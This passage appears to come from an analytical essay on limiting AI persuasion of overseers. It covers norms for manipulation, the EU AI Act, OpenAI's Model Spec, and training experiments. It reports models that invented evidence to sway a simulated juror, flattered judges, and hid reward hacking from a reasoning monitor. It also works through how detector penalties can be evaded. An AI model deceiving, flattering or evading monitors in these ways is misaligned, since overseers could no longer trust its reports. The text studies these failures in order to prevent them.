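This comes to 0.83 at 20% and 0.88 at 99.9%, so the message narrowly fails. A technical choice can therefore affect whether frightening the board into near-certainty counts as deception.

Tarsney is strict about where a message leads people, but not about whether it uses emotion. He rejects definitions that require manipulation to be covert, and he doubts that "bypassing rational deliberation" is the right test. People might skip deliberation because a system is trustworthy, or a system might lead them to wise choices by appealing to their intuitions. If flattery brings the board closer to the view it would endorse after full study, the flattery is neither deceptive nor manipulative by his definition.

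The harrowing story usually passes for the same reason, but whether it does depends on which question is being considered. The story might give the board a more accurate view of whether the drug kills but a less accurate view of how much the patients suffer, in which case it would be deceptive only about the suffering.

### Who could test for better conditions

Tarsney's standard suits voters and consumers better than it suits oversight. The hospital's patient records are not public, so semi-ideal conditions would have to include access to them. A harder problem is that the board might misread the statistics even with plenty of time. An accurate message that corrected the mistake would then move the board away from the belief it would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and would count as deceptive. Tarsney accepts a standard based on people's own conclusions because he wants to avoid paternalism,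 but an overseer needs to know whether the system's answer is correct.

In principle, outside evaluators can apply the test by comparing what people believe before reading an AI system's output, after reading it, and after long study. Tarsney thinks this is unrealistic at scale, because evaluating one model would take thousands of hours of work and companies can cheaply adapt each model into many variants. A dishonest system could also tell the board that its members would agree after another month of reading the records, and the board could not disprove this without spending the month.

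Tarsney therefore proposes that other AI systems do much of the checking. These "defensive systems" would add context to misleading statements and flag models or organizations that often mislead people. They resemble the opponent in a debate, but they would respond to misleading statements on any subject and might reply only once. He expects them to have an advantage because leading people toward the beliefs they would endorse is generally easier than leading them away. The experiments by Costello and colleagues make this less certain, because they found no consistent advantage for the truth. But developers could help a defensive system by giving it full access to the model it monitors and telling that model as little as possible about the defensive system.

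Tarsney also proposes three rules of "extreme transparency" for AI-generated content:

- "Which bot?" rules would require it to identify the specific version of the model that wrote it.
- "What prompt?" rules would require it to include the instructions the model received.
- "Original output" rules would require it to include the model's full, unedited answer.

A code attached to the content could link to all three. The hospital board could then read the prompt to see whether someone had told the system to be as persuasive as possible, and the original output to see whether a manager had deleted the ward with fewer deaths. An outsider can check these facts without deciding what counts as manipulation. The norm is harder to enforce once many people can run a model themselves. Tarsney thinks companies' records of what their models produced are a more promising basis for enforcement than hidden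 watermarks.

He calls this approach "minimal paternalism" because it would attach information and replies to potentially misleading political messages or advertisements rather than ban them. He thinks a government should require this only with strong assurance that the systems writing the replies are politically neutral.

### The European Union's threshold of harm

The EU's AI Act also considers the effects of manipulation, but it sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems whose effects on people meet all of these conditions:

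1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

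The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025), which are not legally binding, contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it must be open about the system's aims, give people relevant and accurate information, and leave them free to evaluate it. This standard combines parts of the disclosure and better-conditions norms. The guidelines also note that a system may learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example through human feedback training.

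Article 5 would probably permit all four hospital messages, because getting a board to stop using a deadly drug does not harm anyone. If the drug were safe and patients died without it, the harrowing story might be illegal, provided regulators considered it manipulative. The legality of a tactic can therefore depend on whether the conclusion was true. Regulators and courts make that judgment instead of the system, which is an improvement, but they may do so years after the board has acted.

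The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Much human feedback training happens at this stage. A contractor who approves a flattering wrong answer suffers no significant harm, but the approval may shape how the system responds to everyone who uses it later.

### Rules that depend on the judge's role

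Under the role norm, the strictest rule would apply at this stage. A ban would protect the contractor and the hospital board, but an app could still nag a person into exercising if that person asked it to.

The developer has to apply the test, since it knows which verdicts become rewards and which determine whether people use a system's work. An outside auditor can use training records and approval procedures to check which verdicts have these roles, without judging anyone's tone or feelings. That makes the role norm easier to verify than the fit or better-conditions norms, though where the ban applies, the auditor would still have to identify non-rational persuasion.

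The boundary between users and judges can move after a conversation ends. If a company decides next year to train on this year's chats, people who seemed to be ordinary users will turn out to have been judges. To prevent this, the company would have to decide in advance how it will use conversations, and keep to that decision.

A dishonest system could also treat an overseer as an ordinary user. It might send the board a plain report and then flatter one of its members in a casual chat the day before the vote. This risk is smaller if the system treats everyone as an overseer unless its developers have told it otherwise. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar default for a different danger, under which OpenAI's model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

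A ban covering oversight can coexist with looser rules elsewhere. Tarsney's main near-term worries are politics and marketing, where nobody is approving an AI system and the role norm would help little. The disclosure norm or his transparency rules could apply there.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for its own models, published in its Model Spec, depend less on the judge's role than on who has asked for what. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) prohibited its assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasizing some viewpoints over others. A system that left out the ward with fewer deaths in order to get the protocol stopped would have violated this rule.

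The same document allowed most persuasion on request. If a user wrote that taxes are bad and asked the assistant to change their mind, the assistant was supposed to argue for taxes. Declining on the grounds that everyone is entitled to their opinion counted as a violation. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the more cautious default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under the later rule, the hospital board hears one-sided advocacy only when it asks for it, much as it would with a patient's story.

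But the reader may not be the person who asked for the advocacy. The October 2025 version let developers (businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) give the assistant a point of view. In one example, a developer told it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know this. A hospital manager could similarly tell the system to argue against the protocol and let the board assume it was neutral. Tarsney's "what prompt?" rule would prevent this misunderstanding.

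OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. This keeps the change visible, but mainly to the person who gave the instruction. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through hidden instructions.

A rule against an assistant pursuing its own agenda also requires someone to decide whose agenda it is pursuing. If the hospital has told the assistant to find dangerous treatments and get them stopped, flattering the board serves the hospital's goal. A dishonest assistant could attribute almost any goal to its users. OpenAI's separate ban on manipulation would still apply if the flattery were manipulative, but deciding that raises the same dispute over what counts as manipulation.

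OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A model that flattered the board to win its approval would break that last rule even if the board never noticed.

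The new version also addresses the main way to abuse the better-conditions norm. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise points the user has overlooked, such as whether they will regret sending an angry email, but it must not act as though the user has already reached the conclusion it expects. The hospital's system could therefore point out what the board had missed and suggest taking more time, but it could not justify pushing the board toward a verdict now on the grounds that the board would probably agree later.

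Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Message (b) is a difficult case because a typical patient's story might help the board understand the harm or pressure it into agreeing, and neither the rule about agendas nor the one about objectivity clearly settles which.

Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI has published test scenarios covering as many of the Model Spec's requirements as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that its models' compliance has improved over time but acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow the document. These tests can show whether a model flatters a user or omits a fact in a given scenario, but not why a judge accepted its answer.

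## How limits on persuasion can be enforced in training

Testing a finished model can show that it uses forbidden methods of persuasion, but only after training has reinforced them. To enforce a limit on persuasion, developers have to stop those methods from earning reward during training. They can penalize the model for using them, or change what the judge receives so that the methods no longer work.

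### Prosecutors rewarded for convincing a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on simulated trials. The trials used records of 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

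The researchers sorted 42 persuasion techniques into 31 permitted and 11 prohibited. Four of the prohibited ones distort the facts, for instance by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, for example threatening the juror, impersonating the court or dictating what the juror should believe. Compliments, appeals to fear or guilt, and time pressure were all permitted, so the experiment tested a norm weaker than a strict ban. The prosecutor could also leave out evidence that favored the defense.

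Training against a skeptical juror, whose belief began at 10%, made the prosecutors far more persuasive. The average rise in the juror's belief grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for a model with four billion parameters, and from 37 to 86 for one with eight billion. Invented claims also increased, from about one per trial to more than six. The smaller model invented evidence in nearly all trials after training against the skeptic, and in 73% after training against a neutral juror, who began at 50%. Inventing evidence carried over to conversations about selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

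In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The prompt told the model acting as prosecutor to "be honest about what you present." Its first argument relied mostly on real evidence, including the discovery of the clothes under a bed, and left the juror at 45%. Its second argument cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the case dated from the Victorian or Edwardian era, before pubs had video cameras.

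The juror was unusually easy to deceive because it could not see the list of evidence and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A hospital board with access to patient records could catch many such fabrications, so these figures probably overstate the effect of training against a judge who checks. They are more relevant to a reward model that is given only the argument.

Wei and colleagues also analyzed 8,800 trials to see which techniques were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals were also associated with larger changes. These correlations don't show that logic alone could have matched the trained prosecutors, but they do suggest that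 honest methods earned some reward and that training gave the models no incentive to prefer them.

### Instructions, examples and penalties

One remedy is to state the rules in the prosecutor's prompt. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined all 42 techniques and prohibited 11 of them reduced the number of prohibited techniques per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. The researchers then also trained the models on 614 examples that contained no prohibited techniques. The reductions were 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one when the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, and 19% and 27% when the models had written the examples themselves.

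These gains faded once the researchers rewarded the models only for changing the juror's belief. The models' written reasoning correctly identified the techniques the prompt prohibited, but the models used them anyway. The critics in debate training similarly did not follow an instruction to be honest when their reward favored something else. But models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples still behaved somewhat better than the others.

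Penalties worked better. An AI detector read each trial, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points of reward for every prohibited technique it used. By comparison, raising the juror's belief from 10% to 100% would earn 0.9 points. All the penalized models also had the rules in their prompt.

| Starting point for penalty training | Model size | Change in prohibited techniques | Change in persuasiveness |
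|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Rules only | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalized models still became more persuasive, but less so than models trained without penalties. In the original runs, persuasiveness rose by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, although those runs began from a different prompt. The best combination balanced persuasion and rule-following similarly to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The researchers saw the same general pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model but did not test anything close to the size of a leading system.

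Teaching the models to recognize false evidence did not have the same benefit. Some of the inventions seem to have been honest mistakes, because the models often judged their own false claims to be true when asked, and their judgment got worse as training went on. The researchers therefore trained the models to tell real evidence from invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used about as many prohibited techniques as before, so training also needs to give models a reason not to make claims they can identify as false.

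### What the penalty missed

The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion. One likely reason is that coercion is visible in the wording, as when a prosecutor tells the juror to update their belief. A detector has to compare the argument with the record to recognize invented evidence. Wei and colleagues found that an AI model could not do this reliably when simply asked to look for fabrications, so they had to make it list each factual claim and match it to the numbered evidence. Most work that needs oversight has no complete list of evidence to check against.

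The form of the penalty may also have contributed. It applied once for each type of prohibited technique, however often the prosecutor used it. Suppose honest argument would leave the juror at 45% and a forged confession would raise this to 95%. The prosecutor would gain 0.5 points from the forgery and lose 0.3 to the penalty, so forging would still raise its score. Five more forgeries in the same trial would add no further penalty. Penalizing every invented claim would make the total penalty grow with each one.

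A penalty also loses force when the detector makes mistakes. If the detector flags a share q of violations and a share h of honest arguments, breaking the rule costs on average an extra

λ(q − h),

where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, q = 90% and h = 5%, this comes to about 0.26 points. If the system finds wording that gets half of its violations past the detector, the cost falls to about 0.14. The developer would then need a penalty of more than 1.1 points to deter the forged confession. But a penalty that large also makes false alarms expensive. If the detector tends to mistake accurate but vivid evidence for a violation, the system will learn to leave such evidence out.

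It is hard to tell how much of this evasion happened in the experiment, because the same Qwen model acted as juror, detector and final auditor. If the prosecutors had found wording that the detector missed, the auditor would probably have missed it too, making the penalty look more successful than it was. The researchers got similar results with a different model as the juror, but this does not solve the problem with the auditor. Doctoral students also reviewed the AI's findings on 30 trials, some of them from penalized models, and agreed with 95% of the findings overall and 91% for the six most common prohibited techniques. This is reassuring, though the students were checking the AI's answers rather than looking for violations from scratch, and none of the trials came from the end of the 200-step penalty training, when evasion would be most likely.

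Other research gives reason to doubt that an AI detector would be this reliable elsewhere. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to compare pairs of answers in both orders. When all the answers came from a single model, as they do in training, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. The judges were rating general quality, not looking for manipulation, and newer models may do better. Random inconsistency would weaken a penalty without making it useless, but a consistent blind spot is more dangerous because training can teach a model to exploit it.

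### Penalizing the signs of a problem

A system can also respond to a penalty by hiding the signs that the detector looks for. Google found this in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize its models' written reasoning.

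Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

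The comparison with persuasion holds only in part. In Google's run, the reasoning was evidence of the hacking, and the model could stop writing about a hack and still carry it out. But flattery in a message to the board is itself the misconduct. If a penalty removes it, the board no longer reads it, whatever the system was thinking when it wrote the message.

The comparison is closer when developers penalize a sign that usually accompanies manipulation. Penalizing emotional words would teach the system to frighten the board in a clinical tone, and penalizing false statements would favor misleading selections of true ones. If developers penalized a system for reasoning about the board's weaknesses, they could get the same result as Google, in which the reasoning looks better but the behavior doesn't improve.

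Some training pressure on reasoning may be tolerable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a weaker model could catch reward hacking by reading a stronger model's reasoning, and that including such a monitor in the reward improved the stronger model when optimization against the monitor was light. Google's run shows how the same approach can fail. A safer plan is to penalize what the system sends to the judge, leave its reasoning alone, and use the reasoning to check whether the penalty is working. Developers could also keep a second detector out of training. If the training detector finds fewer violations over time but the second does not, the system has probably learned to evade the first.

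### Changing what the judge reads

Developers can partly avoid the detector problem by changing the message before the judge sees it. The simplest measure is a length limit, which kept critics from overwhelming the judge in debate training. But a system limited to 100 words can still choose them for their persuasive effect.

Neutral rewriting targets style more directly. Another AI model turns each report into a plain list of claims and evidence. The board sees only that list, and the system's reward during training depends on the board's verdict. Flattery then doesn't raise the reward, so training doesn't reinforce it, and nobody has to decide which sentences count as flattery. In the earlier model of a developer choosing the best-rated of 100 answers, rewriting that halved the spread of rhetorical force from 2 to 1 would raise the expected quality of the chosen answer from 1.12 to 1.77.

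How well this works depends on whether the rhetoric can be separated from the reasons. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a case where separation is easy. They added persuasive sentences to incorrect math solutions and had 14 AI judges score them from 0 to 5. One sentence complimented the judge's expertise, another claimed an expert had checked the work, and another said the judge had approved of similar reasoning before. All the judges were susceptible to some degree, with scores rising by up to 8%. GPT-4o, the most robust, lowered its scores in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and test, which suggests that rhetoric can also backfire. Deleting the added sentence would remove the effect completely, because the math had not changed.

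Rewriting would do much less to stop a plausible but wrong explanation from misleading a judge. Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications misled the AI judges they tested about as often as persuasive ones did. Keeping the answer visibly separate from the argument might help more. When the researchers merged the two into one passage, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the usual format.

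The rewriting model also reads the system's argument, so the system could learn to influence it. The rewriting model might restate a misleading claim more cleanly, or repair a weak argument by filling in missing steps. Like a ban, rewriting should apply only to the system's own argument and leave patients' testimony unchanged.

### Preparing the judge

Another approach is to warn the judge instead of changing the message. Hwang and colleagues told an AI judge to ignore persuasion and mark only the quality of the solution. This reduced the effect of some techniques, including appeals to pity, but not others, such as mentioning the effort put into the work. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge often used the persuasive sentence in its justification. They tested only one model, now old, on one set of problems. The results are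 consistent with the uneven results of caution instructions for judges of images, and with the finding that jurors often fail to disregard evidence when told to.

A judge can also try to solve the problem before assessing someone else's answer. When Cai and colleagues had AI judges do this, their rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 13%, about half the improvement from telling them to be conservative. The judges also accepted more right answers than they had without any explanation, so they had not simply become stricter.

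Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasion. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, and the share of wrong answers it rejected still fell by seven percentage points with persuasive explanations. A developer could have a program reject every answer that differs from the judge's own, but then the judge could never learn from a stronger system.

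The hospital board probably can't analyze thousands of patient records before reading the system's report. But it can write down in advance what difference in death rates would persuade it to stop the drug protocol and which other explanations the report must rule out. Feng and colleagues found that having AI judges write their own criteria reduced inconsistent comparisons by 16%. Greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy, but a board that has set its standard beforehand will at least notice if a harrowing story makes it want to lower the standard.

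### Enforcing a strict ban and the weaker norms

These measures make some rules much easier to enforce than others, depending mainly on how much information a detector needs beyond the text itself.

| Rule | What a detector needs | Use as a penalty | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ban | Only the text for compliments and threats, but the facts for exaggerated fear | Good for conspicuous violations, poor for subtle ones | Samples of messages to judges |
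| Fit | The facts, and a view of how strong a feeling they deserve | Poor | Whether a story is typical |
| Disclosure | A full account of the methods used | Poor, because incomplete lists can pass | Lists of methods against drafts and prompts |
| Sufficiency | The judge's verdict on a plain version | Unnecessary if only that verdict earns reward | Which version the judge saw first |
| Better conditions | What the judge would believe after long study | Too slow for most training | A few cases studied at length |
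| Role | Which verdicts train or approve systems, then the same as for a strict ban | Same as for a strict ban | Training and approval records |

Violations of a strict ban are easier to penalize than violations of the fit norm, because a detector can flag praise for the board without having to determine whether the board deserves it. The larger reduction in coercion in the Old Bailey experiment suggests that training can remove such visible violations fairly well, though this is an inference because the experiment permitted compliments and appeals to fear.

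The procedure for the sufficiency norm records the judge's verdict on the plain argument before the judge sees any story. In training, developers could rewrite the argument neutrally and reward the model based only on that first verdict. They would then need no detector for flattery or appeals to fear, and an auditor could confirm from the records that the plain version came first. The developers would still need someone to check the claims against the evidence.
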